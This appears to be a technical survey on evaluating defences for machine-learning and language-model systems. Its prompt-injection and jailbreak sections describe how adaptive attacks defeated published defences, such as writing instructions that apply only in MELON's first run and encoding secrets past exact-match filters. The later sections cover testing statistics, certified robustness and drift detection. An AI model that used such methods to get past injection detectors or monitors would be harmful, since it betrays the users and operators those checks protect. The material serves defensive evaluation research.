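*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* concluded that nobody had shown the ideas behind the thirteen defences to work, but it didn't dismiss those ideas as worthless. It also said that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because each defence had needed its own analysis. This is less true now that attacking programs can use language models to read a description of a defence and plan around it.

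A combination of defences can also seem more robust than it is when an attack targets only one of them. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested detectors for malicious prompts on sets of 20 adapted attacks. One detector went from 19 detections to none. Another, which looks for sudden changes in writing style, went from 20 to none, but a stack of several detectors still caught all 20 of those inputs. This is weaker evidence for the stack than it appears, because the attack was designed to evade only the style detector. An attacker who knew about the stack would have tried to evade all of it.

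### Twelve defences for language models

Most attacks on language models are jailbreaks or prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to break its own rules. In a prompt injection, someone else hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, so that it acts for the attacker instead of the user. Developers commonly test defences on published collections of these attacks. The attacks worked against some model when they were written, but a newer defence may have been built or trained with them in mind.

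*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested twelve published defences with adaptive attacks. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

All four families of attack used the same loop: propose a text, score the result, keep the best candidates and update the method.

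- Gradient attacks estimate which words to swap from the model's internal calculations. The team found these unreliable for language models and used them against only one defence.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking language model by rewarding it for progress. The attacker also received the section of each paper that explained the defence.
- Search attacks ask a language model to rewrite the most promising earlier attempts, using the target's responses and a score from a second model, for up to 800 queries.
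- Human attackers took part in an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

The defences also fell into four groups. One group contained three defences that changed only the prompt. Spotlighting marks off the trusted text with special delimiters, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds wording optimised to block jailbreaks. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks for assistants that use tools, the built-in fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, while adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. People in the contest found 265 working attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. Reinforcement learning attacks succeeded against RPO 98% of the time.

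Three more defences trained the model on examples of attacks. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had a reported success rate of 2% against Meta SecAlign, and search raised it to 96%. Attacks found by reinforcement learning succeeded against Circuit Breakers and StruQ in every case, often with text that imitated instructions from the system's operator. Four other defences (Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor) put a separate classifier before or after the model. Attacks found by search succeeded against PIGuard 71% of the time and against the other three at least 90% of the time, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model.

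The last two defences relied on a secret. Data Sentinel gives a model a hidden test phrase to repeat and treats the input as hostile if the model fails to repeat it. The attackers found inputs that passed this test and still redirected the main model about as well as with no defence. MELON runs the assistant a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the assistant takes the same actions again. Search succeeded 76% of the time on one model when the attacker didn't know about the second run. With a full description of MELON, the attacker learned to write instructions that applied only in the first run, and success rose to 95%.

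The contrast between 1% and 95% is real but depends on the model. The 1% comes from pairing Spotlighting with a model already trained to resist injections. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fixed attack succeeded against Spotlighting 28% of the time. This table gives the share of up to 80 AgentDojo scenarios in which each kind of attack worked on two of the models:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
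|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never succeeded on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so a developer who used it to test any of these products would have seen a perfect score that the model would have achieved without the product. Nasr and colleagues write that the prompting defences made the models no more robust. Spotlighting may be an exception, since in their figures it lowered the search's success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, although they also say that results vary a lot between runs. PIGuard was partly successful, but with it Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 39% of its ordinary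 tasks instead of 74%.

Even this search was too weak to serve as a final test. In the 29 scenarios that both the search and the contest covered, the search succeeded in 69%, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario. The comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them worked on each scenario while the search ran once. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

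Attackers have improved since. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) used 16 AI agents on each scenario, working in teams and sharing notes and lists of their best attempts. When the agents ran on any of three smaller Gemini models, they had 150 queries to break Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and it resisted in all 100 scenarios. When they ran on Gemini 4 Argon itself, it resisted in 87. An evaluator with only the smaller models would have reported a perfect score. Injections that people had written in a public contest also succeeded less than 1% of the time when transferred to recent Gemini models. That rate isn't directly comparable with the agents' results, because the agents were trying to trigger harmless actions unrelated to the user's request, and a model may resist harmful ones more.

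Static testing is still common. Jain, Hartmann and Li say in *Adaptive Adversaries* that most safety benchmarks for agents still use attacks collected beforehand. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), which presents a jailbreak defence, is unusually open about testing only fixed attacks. It says that omitting adaptive attacks is common in its field, and it claims no robustness against an attacker who adapts.

### Miscounted successes

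A strong attack doesn't help if the evaluator miscounts the results. Carlini (2024), in *yet another broken defense*, found a bug in the evaluation code of an image defence that a leading security conference had accepted. Changing one line reduced the model's accuracy to zero. The developers added a component to stop this, but he broke the new version with another one-line change.

Evaluation errors can also overstate an attack's success. When Nasr and colleagues attacked StruQ, their reinforcement-learning attack raised its score by repeating a phrase many times, which worked because language models tend to echo repeated text. The higher score did not reflect a weakness in StruQ. The team checked all its successful attacks by hand to exclude such cases.

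Many evaluators use another language model to judge the results, and that model has blind spots of its own. AlcaTRAz uses the same automated judge to tune its rules and to score the final result, so the rules may partly be fitted to that judge's mistakes. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) reports that the measured benefit of a guardrail (a filter around a language model) depended on which text the evaluator let the guardrail read during scoring. With the attack, prompts, defence and judge all unchanged, the benefit was statistically significant in three of four comparisons or in none, depending on that choice, and a stronger attack wouldn't have exposed the problem.

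### An output filter with no recorded leaks

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, April 2026) reported a defence that an adaptive attacker didn't break. The system prompt, which holds the operator's hidden instructions to a model, contained three secrets, including an access token. An attacking program sent ten messages per round to extract them, refining the five that had worked best. The attacker and the defended model both ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off. The study covered nine configurations and more than 20,000 attacks.

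A response scored 0.30 for each secret it contained, 0.10 for the assistant's name, and 0.05 for each run of seven or more words copied from the system prompt. Any score above zero counted as a leak, and 0.9 counted as critical.

| Configuration | Result |
|---|---|
| No defence | Full disclosure in round 9 |
| Screening of incoming messages | Critical in round 39 |
| Security rules in the prompt | Critical in round 49 |
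| Markers around the user's text | Critical in round 84 |
| Stated priority of operator over user | Critical in round 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | Critical in round 277 |
| All defences except the output filter | Highest score 0.10 in 500 rounds |
| Output filter alone | No leaks in 500 rounds |
| All defences together | No leaks in 500 rounds |

None of the five single defences that later failed had reached the critical level after 25 rounds, so a short test would have made them look much better than they were. The output filter is ordinary application code that blocks any response containing text from the system prompt. Deep and colleagues ran each of the two configurations with this filter three times and recorded no leaks. They report 15,000 attacks, but six runs of 5,000 would make 30,000.

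The filter and the scorer check for nearly the same thing. The filter blocks any response that contains a secret word for word, and the scorer doesn't count a secret that is reworded, encoded or spelled out letter by letter. A score of zero was therefore almost guaranteed as long as the filter's code worked. The attacker also used this score to choose which messages to refine, so it wasn't steered toward encoded leaks, the obvious way around such a filter. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that encoding could defeat both the filter and the scorer.

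The result does show that a fixed rule can block an exact string no matter how thoroughly an attacker has persuaded the model. This works for passwords and tokens, which an operator can list in advance, but not for harmful advice or misleading summaries, which have no fixed wording to search for. In some of the campaigns, the attacker also learned about secrets from changes in the model's refusals, which a filter that only matches text wouldn't detect. The researchers used single messages and tested the defences on only one model. Several of them work for Swept AI, a company that sells this kind of testing.

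Their claim that every defence relying on the model broke also needs qualifying. With every defence except the output filter in place, 23 of 5,000 attacks counted as leaks, but none scored above 0.10, and revealing a single secret would have scored 0.30. So that configuration also protected all three secrets, at least by the exact-match measure. The safest of their recommendations is to keep secrets out of the prompt, because the model can't leak them if it doesn't have them.

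For an assistant that can act, the closest equivalent to an output filter is a fixed rule outside the model about which actions it may take. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested one such system, Progent, with a small open model. Progent cut the success rate of AgentDojo's attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written by hand to defeat it succeeded 2.6% of the time. The lower rate suggests that the new attack was weak, since a competent adaptive attacker could always use AgentDojo's attacks instead. Narisetty and colleagues treat the result as one small data point and leave stronger attacks for later.

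### Can a test that every defence fails rank them?

An attacker with unlimited time and computing power might break any defence that depends on a learned model. If every defence fails against such an attacker, the test results don't help an operator choose between them. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) argues that defences are "penalized for incompleteness" because they have to hold across many models, datasets and attackers, while an attack only has to work once, under favourable conditions. *AgentSecBench* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, tests every defence against the same fixed set of attacks so that the results are comparable, and leaves out adaptive attackers.

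Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to know whether each defence works, not how hard it is to break, and that their figures aren't meant for comparing defences. They assume plentiful computing power because security researchers normally do. They accept that a defence, like encryption, can be secure merely because breaking it takes too much computation, but not if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in 24 hours. Athalye and colleagues wrote similarly in 2018 that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one doesn't make a defence more robust.

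This is a good answer to a developer who claims near-zero attack success, because one affordable attack refutes the claim. It doesn't help an operator choose among imperfect products. The objection also goes too far by supposing that every defence would fail. Nasr and colleagues left out systems such as CaMeL, in which the assistant plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text, because their attack was bound to fail in most of the scenarios. Such systems suit only some tasks, but unlimited tries wouldn't change that result.

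Nor does a ranking require fixed attacks. An evaluator can give every defence the same attacking program and the same number of queries, and let the program adapt to each. Kurakin and colleagues did this with seven models, switching off Gemini's external filters. The table gives the share of 100 scenarios in which each model resisted every attempt:

| Model under attack | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, up to 320 queries |
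|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70% | 31% | 6% |
| Kimi K3 | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3% | 1% | 1% |

With the largest budget, the bottom four models are tied, so a stronger test does erase some differences, as the objection predicts. But the leading model is still far ahead, and its vulnerability shows up only against the stronger attacker. With 100 scenarios, gaps of three or four points are too small to mean much.

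Evaluators can also measure what a success costs. *TRACE* (2026) divides the attacker's average effort per target, $\bar{b}$, by the share of targets on which he succeeds:

$$\hat{c} = \frac{\bar{b}}{\mathrm{ASR}}$$

If an attacker spends 20 queries per target on an undefended model and succeeds on 80% of targets, he uses 25 queries per success. A defence that raises his effort to 150 queries per target and lowers his success rate to 30% increases this to 500 queries per success, 20 times as many. This measure is undefined when no attack succeeds, and it depends on when the attacker gives up on a target.

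A defence can also take several times more effort to evade than another and still be easy to evade. In *PIArena* (2026), an adaptive attack needed an average of 1.0 rounds of refinement per sample against the weakest of seven defences and 4.6 against the strongest. The average attack took about eight seconds, so even the strongest defence wouldn't delay an attacker for long.

A weak attack can also make a model look harder to evade than it is. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) counts the computation that jailbreaks require but doesn't adapt them to the defence, so an attacker who knows the defence might need much less. In Deep and colleagues' comparison of undefended models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 disclosed everything within 10 rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to reach its highest score. However, each model was attacked by a copy of itself, so Claude may have been harder to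 break, worse at attacking, or both. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) proposes a more careful comparison: run the same range of attacks, from weak to strong, on every model and measure how fast the worst error found grows. The resulting ranking reflects only the worst cases those attacks found, so an attack designed for one of the models could still reverse it.

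## How much testing would rule a blind spot out?

Suppose an evaluator draws 300 altered files at random from a large pool, and the malware filter catches them all. If the filter misses a share $p$ of the pool and the draws are independent, the chance of this clean result is $(1-p)^{300}$. That is 74% for a filter that misses one file in 1,000 and 4.9% for a filter that misses one in 100. By the usual convention, the evaluator rules out any miss rate that would have given a clean result less than 5% of the time. Solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ gives the upper bound:

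$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 clean trials, the miss rate could still be as high as 1%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 clean trials, and lowering it to one in a million takes 3 million.

Medical researchers use the same bound for side effects that nobody observed in a small trial, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives it for that purpose. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of such a trial to ask both how many patients the investigators studied and how thoroughly they looked for side effects. The bound assumes that the evaluator would have noticed any failure.

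Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this reasoning to AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful prompts. A model that passes all 520 could still have a failure rate as high as 0.57%. Kaur also calculates how much a clean result should shift belief between two possible failure rates. If the rate is either 1% or 0.5%, 520 clean trials multiply the odds of the lower rate by about 14. If it is either 0.1% or 0.05%, the odds rise by a factor of only 1.3. A benchmark of this size is good evidence about common failures but very weak evidence about rare ones. Even 100,000 clean trials would less than double the odds that a developer had halved a failure rate of one in 100,000.

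### Repeated tries

Attackers benefit from many tries too. If each try has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or 63%. In 3,000 tries it is 95%. An attacker limited to 200 submissions a day would need 5 days to make 1,000 tries and 15 days to make 3,000.

After $n$ trials with no failures, the failure rate could still be $3/n$. At that rate, an attacker who also makes $n$ attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To be confident that the attacker's chance is below 5%, the evaluator needs about 58 failure-free trials for every attempt the attacker can make.

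The 63% figure is correct if every try has the same chance of working. Suppose instead that half of an attacker's harmful requests never work and the other half work once in 500 tries. The average is still one in 1,000, but 1,000 tries at each request succeed on only 43% of the requests. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore gives each harmful request its own success probability, and uses a few tries per request to estimate the success rate for many more.

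### Attackers who choose their inputs

The $3/n$ bound applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the test inputs. In the linear example from the section on searching, a random allowed change got the file past the filter about once in 384 tries. A test of 300 random changes would have a 46% chance of finding nothing, but an attacker who knows the weights succeeds on the first try.

Random testing can become useless as the number of features grows. In the earlier example with 1,000 features, the worst allowed change moved the score by 100, while a typical random change moved it by 1.8. If a malicious file scores 20, an evaluator could try billions of random changes and never see an evasion. The evaluator's bound on the rate of random failures would be correct, but it wouldn't apply to an attacker who chooses changes deliberately.

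An evaluator can instead count runs of an attack. If projected gradient descent fails on all 300 randomly drawn files, it probably succeeds on fewer than 1% of such files, but a better attack might succeed on all of them. Kaur points out that a measured failure rate depends on the attack procedure and the scoring rule as well as on the model.

A strong attack can also make a clean result much more informative. In one of Kaur's hypothetical cases, an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A single failed attack then makes the odds that the model is safe nine times higher. With benchmark prompts, it would take about 4,400 in a row without a failure to shift the odds as far toward a failure rate of 0.05% rather than 0.1%. But if the attack also succeeded against 90% of safe models, its failure would not be evidence that the model is safe or unsafe.

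### One round against fifteen

Jain and colleagues measured how much an attacker gains by reacting to the model. Their benchmark, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, has 21 scenarios. In one, the defending model is a coding assistant whose context includes a previous user's password. In another, it decides whether to accept a conference paper, and the attacker writes the rebuttal to the reviews. The attacker is also a language model and has up to 15 rounds. It is given its earlier attempts, the defender's replies and feedback from the scoring program, while the defender starts each round with no memory of the previous one. Three attacking models each faced three defenders five times per scenario, making 945 contests in total.

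This table shows the share of contests that the attacker had won by each round:

| Rounds allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 defending | GPT-5.4 defending | Gemini 2.5 Pro defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

These figures are from the July 2026 text. The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gave a range of 8.3% to 19.0% after 15 rounds.

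Claude and GPT-5.4 each had no failures in 315 first rounds, which by the $3/n$ rule would put their failure rates below 1%. That may well be true of opening messages, but the same attackers succeeded much more often than that with 14 more tries.

Repetition alone could explain some of the rise. Across all three defenders, attackers won 3 of 945 first rounds. At that rate, fifteen independent tries would produce at least one win 4.7% of the time, compared with the 11.4% observed. Three wins are too few to rule out repetition as the whole explanation, since the true first-round rate could be as high as 0.9%, which would give 13%. A separate experiment on three scenarios gives stronger evidence that repetition is not the whole explanation. Attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers who had 15 tries but couldn't see that history won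 none.

The success rates were still rising at round 15, so a longer test would probably have found more. The rates also depend on what counts as a leak. A broader check that also counted protected text quoted inside a refusal raised the total from 108 wins to 152. In a scenario about confidential vendor assessments, it raised Claude's failures from 0 to 11 out of 15 contests. Some of the added cases only repeated text that the attacker had supplied, so the broader count may be too high.

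### Curves under a fixed query budget

Longer searches find more inputs that fool a model, so a robustness score means little without the search effort behind it. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) proposes reporting an accuracy curve, like those in AttackBench, for each of three search budgets. The attacks look for the smallest change to each image that makes the model err, so the results give its robust accuracy at every limit on the size of the change. The budgets are 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image, where a query is one forward or backward pass through the model. To divide a budget among attacks, a program repeatedly adds the queries that move the curve closest to the best known one, relative to how many queries are added. Each larger budget includes all the queries of the smaller ones, so extra effort can lower the curve but never raise it.

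On one ImageNet model, with an $\ell_2$ limit of 3, AutoAttack left a robust accuracy of 20.3%. The new combination lowered it to 16.8%, 15.7% and then 15.5% as the budget grew. The last 4,000 queries made almost no difference, which suggests that these attacks would find little more. Another kind of attack might, especially if the model masks its gradients, because every attack in the collection relies on gradients. At the usual $\ell_\infty$ limit, the combination did at least as well as AutoAttack on only 5 of the 13 models held back for testing.

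The curves also show how much a ranking depends on the limit. When Scionis and colleagues varied the $\ell_2$ limit, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places in AutoAttack's ranking. An evaluator choosing between two models can sometimes stop early. If a new model's curve after 4,000 queries is already below the old model's curve after 12,000, more queries from the same set can't reverse the result.

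### Forecasting from the tail

Failed attacks also contain information that a count of successes leaves out. A prompt the model refuses may have anywhere from a one-in-a-million to a one-in-fifty chance of producing a harmful answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this chance the prompt's elicitation probability, and uses the highest values in a small test to predict the highest value among many more prompts.

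They convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which rises with $p$. Let $Q_\psi(n)$ be the score that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, predicts that for many distributions the highest scores follow a straight line:

$$\log \frac{1}{n} = a\,Q_\psi(n) + b$$

The method fits $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test and extends the line. Suppose the riskiest of 1,000 test prompts has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the score on the fitted line rises by 0.5 with each tenfold increase in prompts. The forecast elicitation probability of the riskiest prompt is then about 0.02% among 10,000 prompts, 0.6% among 100,000 and 4.6% among a million.

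Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models with prompts asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have been far off. Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the riskiest prompt would work more than half the time.

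The forecast assumes that the test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution, which is reasonable if users keep asking the same sorts of questions. An attacker who studies the model and adapts breaks this assumption, and Jones and colleagues did not test that case. The fit also depends on only ten prompts, so a different sample could noticeably change the line.

### Certificates from randomised smoothing

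Random trials can support a guarantee against deliberate changes if the operator also changes the classifier. In randomised smoothing, the operator adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the original classifier on each copy, and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that this answer stays the same for every change with a straight-line length below

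$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $p_A$ is the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer, and $p_B$ is the probability of the runner-up. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius is $0.25 \times (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64$.

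The proof works because a small change to the input moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly. The old and new clouds overlap, which limits how much any classifier's answers can differ between them. In the worst case, the original classifier is linear and the change points straight at its boundary. Even then, it takes a change of 0.64 to lower the 90% to 50%, where the answer could flip. The proof makes no assumptions about the original classifier, so masked gradients can't produce a false certificate.

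The operator has to estimate $p_A$ by sampling, so the zero-failure bound applies again. If all $n$ noisy copies get the same answer, $p_A$ is at least $0.05^{1/n}$ with 95% confidence. With noise of 0.5, 300 unanimous copies give a certified radius of about 1.16, and 100,000 give only about 2.0. A change of length 1 could alter a thousand pixels by 8 each on the scale from 0 to 255. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image and allowed a 0.1% chance of a wrong certificate, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet image. Their best model at a radius of 0.5 gave a correct, certified answer for 49% of images and had 67% accuracy with no attack. At a radius of 3, the best certified accuracy was 12%.

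A certificate covers one input to one model. It guarantees that the answer stays the same for any change to the input within a given radius, but that answer may be wrong. If a smoothed malware filter lets a malicious file through, that verdict can be certified too. Cohen and colleagues proved that the radius can't be extended without knowing more about the original classifier, because for any larger change, some classifier with the same probabilities would give a different answer once smoothed.

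The distance is also a poor measure of the changes many attackers make. Shifting a picture sideways by a few pixels can change thousands of values by large amounts, although a person would hardly notice. Like a test limited to small feature changes, a certificate for a malware filter can fail to cover packing, which can move a program's feature vector far beyond the radius.

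## How does drift detection tell that incoming data has changed?

A robustness test or certificate covers only inputs that an evaluator collected or made beforehand, while drift detection deals with inputs that arrive later. Most detectors compare a live window, such as the last day's files, with a reference window of older files, often the model's training data. They check whether the two windows differ by more than chance would explain. Other detectors score each file separately.

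The choice of windows affects what a detector can find. A long live window reduces random variation but delays detection, because many files in the window predate the change. With a fixed reference, a slow change adds up until it is large enough to detect. A detector that compares each week with the week before adapts to legitimate changes but can miss a slow change completely.

### The population stability index

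Banks commonly check their credit-scoring models with the population stability index. They may have to wait 12 months to learn whether a new customer defaults, so they look for changes in the customers themselves, as du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) explain in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*. The bank divides a feature, or the model's output score, into $k$ groups. If $q_j$ is the share of reference inputs in group $j$ and $P_j$ is the share of live inputs, the index is

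$$\mathrm{PSI} = \sum_{j=1}^{k} (P_j - q_j)\,\ln\frac{P_j}{q_j}$$

Suppose a malware filter's operator groups files into small, medium and large, and the shares change from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.4, 0.3, 0.3):

$$(-0.1)\ln 0.8 + 0 + 0.1\ln 1.5 = 0.022 + 0.041 = 0.063$$

By convention, an index below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and 0.25 or more a substantial one, so this result would raise no alarm. These cut-offs come from Edward Lewis's 1994 book *An Introduction to Credit Scoring*. Du Pisanie and colleagues say that such rules of thumb are hard to justify statistically because they ignore the number of inputs and the number of groups. If nothing has changed and the reference window is large, the index still averages about $(k-1)/m$ by chance, where $m$ is the number of live inputs. With 50 live files in three size groups, chance would produce an index of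 0.063 or more about a fifth of the time. With 1,000 files, an index that high would almost never occur without a real change.

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, measured how often this causes false alarms. He drew 30 daily batches from one census dataset with 14 features, so there was no real drift to detect. He used ten groups per feature and a cut-off of 0.2. With 50 records a day, the index raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 150 records it raised one on about 12 days, and with 300 on none. This is one small experiment, but we would expect this pattern from the formula, since with ten groups and 50 records the average index for a single feature is about 0.18 even without drift.

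A moving reference can hide a slow change. If the file sizes in the example changed in ten equal weekly steps, comparing each week with the one before would never give an index above 0.001, even though the index against a fixed reference would reach 0.063. The index also becomes infinite when a group is empty in one window, which could happen the first time a new file type appears.

### Tests on one feature and on many

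The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares two cumulative distributions. For every value $z$, it takes the share of inputs at or below $z$ in each window, and finds the largest gap:

$$D = \max_z \left|F_{\text{reference}}(z) - F_{\text{live}}(z)\right|$$

In the file-size example, the cumulative shares are 0.5, 0.8 and 1 in the reference window and 0.4, 0.7 and 1 in the live window, so the largest gap is 0.1. With a large reference window and a continuous feature such as the exact file size, chance produces a gap above about $1.36/\sqrt{m}$ only 5% of the time, where $m$ is the number of files in the live window. A gap of 0.1 would therefore count as drift once the live window held about 185 files. Related tests give more weight to other parts of the distribution. According to DataEval's *Drift*, a guide to a software library for monitoring data, the Anderson-Darling test emphasises the extremes.

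A KS test examines one feature at a time, so it can miss a change in how features combine. Suppose half of all files connect to the internet and half encrypt other files. The two features used to be independent, but now the same files do both. Each feature still appears in 50% of files, so no test on either feature alone will detect the change.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can find such a change because it compares whole inputs. It uses a kernel $\kappa(a,b)$, a measure of similarity that is 1 for identical inputs and close to 0 for very different ones. In essence, it computes

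$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \overline{\kappa}(\text{reference, reference}) + \overline{\kappa}(\text{live, live}) - 2\,\overline{\kappa}(\text{reference, live})$$

where each $\overline{\kappa}$ is the average similarity over pairs of inputs. If both windows come from the same distribution, files are as similar across windows as within them, and the result is about zero. In the example, coding each property as 0 or 1 and using the kernel $e^{-\lVert a-b\rVert^2}$ gives $0.468 + 0.568 - 2 \times 0.468 = 0.10$.

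The detector checks whether 0.10 is more than chance by pooling the files, splitting them at random into two new windows, and recomputing the figure. It repeats this perhaps 100 times and raises an alarm if fewer than 5% of the shuffled results are at least as large as the original. The computation grows with the square of the number of files because the method compares every pair.

A detector can also train a second classifier to tell old files from new ones, using half of each window for training and the rest for testing. If nothing has changed, the classifier can only guess, so its accuracy on equal numbers of old and new files will be about 50%. With 1,000 test files, it would reach 53% or more by chance only about 3% of the time. The method also identifies the files that look newest, so an analyst can inspect those first. But the operator has to remove any feature that always rises with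 time, such as a serial number, because the classifier could use it to separate any two windows.

### Detectors that follow the model's errors

The methods so far need no correct labels, but they detect changes in the data and not failures of the model. If labels are available, the operator can monitor the error rate directly. The Drift Detection Method (DDM), which Gama and colleagues published in 2004, keeps a running error rate $p$ over $n$ labelled inputs and its standard deviation $s = \sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. It remembers the values at which $p + s$ was lowest and raises an alarm when

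$$p + s \ge p_{\min} + 3\,s_{\min}$$

Suppose a model has made errors on 5% of its first 1,000 labelled files, its lowest error rate so far. The alarm level is then 7.1%. If the error rate on new files doubles to 10%, DDM should raise an alarm after about 400 more files. If the same change came after 10,000 files at 5%, DDM would need about 960 more, because the older results dilute the new ones.

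ADWIN (adaptive windowing), published by Bifet and Gavaldà in 2007, avoids this by discarding old results. It keeps a window of recent errors and correct answers and looks for a point that splits it into an older and a newer part with clearly different error rates. When it finds one, it reports drift and drops the older part. The window grows while the error rate is stable and shrinks after a change, so the operator doesn't have to choose its length.

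DDM and ADWIN can both be unreliable at their default settings. In *What Changed?*, Oda (2026) ran them on synthetic data streams of 20,000 inputs each, with ten streams of each kind. DDM raised an alarm in 80% of the streams in which nothing changed. ADWIN raised fewer false alarms but missed 60% of the changes in one kind of stream, where the correct boundary between classes had shifted.

The larger problem is getting labels. Kalný, Jureček and Stamp (2026) note in *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* that malware analysts often learn the correct label only after a long delay, which limits the use of methods based on the error rate. Oda found that when labels arrived 1,000 inputs late, his own detector took exactly 1,000 inputs longer to find a change in the relation between inputs and labels, but no longer to find a change in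 the inputs alone.

Analysts also can't label everything. By one published estimate, an average company can label 80 files a day. The example filter from the first section lets through about 989,500 files a day, of which 500 are malware. If analysts labelled 80 of these at random, they would find one piece of missed malware about every 25 days. If the number of misses doubled overnight, they would find one about every 12 days, and they would need months to be sure that anything had changed.

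### Estimating the share of malware from the filter's verdicts

If the share of malicious files changes but the files within each class look the same as before, the operator can estimate the new share without labels. Let $\pi$ be the malicious share, TPR the detection rate and FPR the false positive rate. The share of files that the filter flags is $\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\pi + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\pi)$, so

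$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{\text{flagged share} - \mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}}$$

The example filter, which catches 95% of malware and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean files, normally flags 1.049% of all files, which gives an estimate that 1% are malware. When a criminal campaign doubles that share, the filter flags 1.998% of files and the estimate rises to 2%. With more than two classes, the same calculation uses the model's confusion matrix, a table of how often it mistakes each class for each other class. The matrix must be invertible, meaning that different class shares always produce different patterns of verdicts.

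Evasion breaks the assumption behind this estimate. In the earlier example, the filter misses all 3,000 daily files from a new malware family. It flags only 0.764% of files, so the formula estimates that malware has fallen to 0.7% of traffic when the true share is still 1%. An operator who sees only the verdicts would mistake the successful attack for a drop in malware. The estimate also depends on accurate error rates. If the real false positive rate were 0.2% and only one file in 1,000 were malicious, the estimate would be about twice the true share.

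### Which batch detectors work best?

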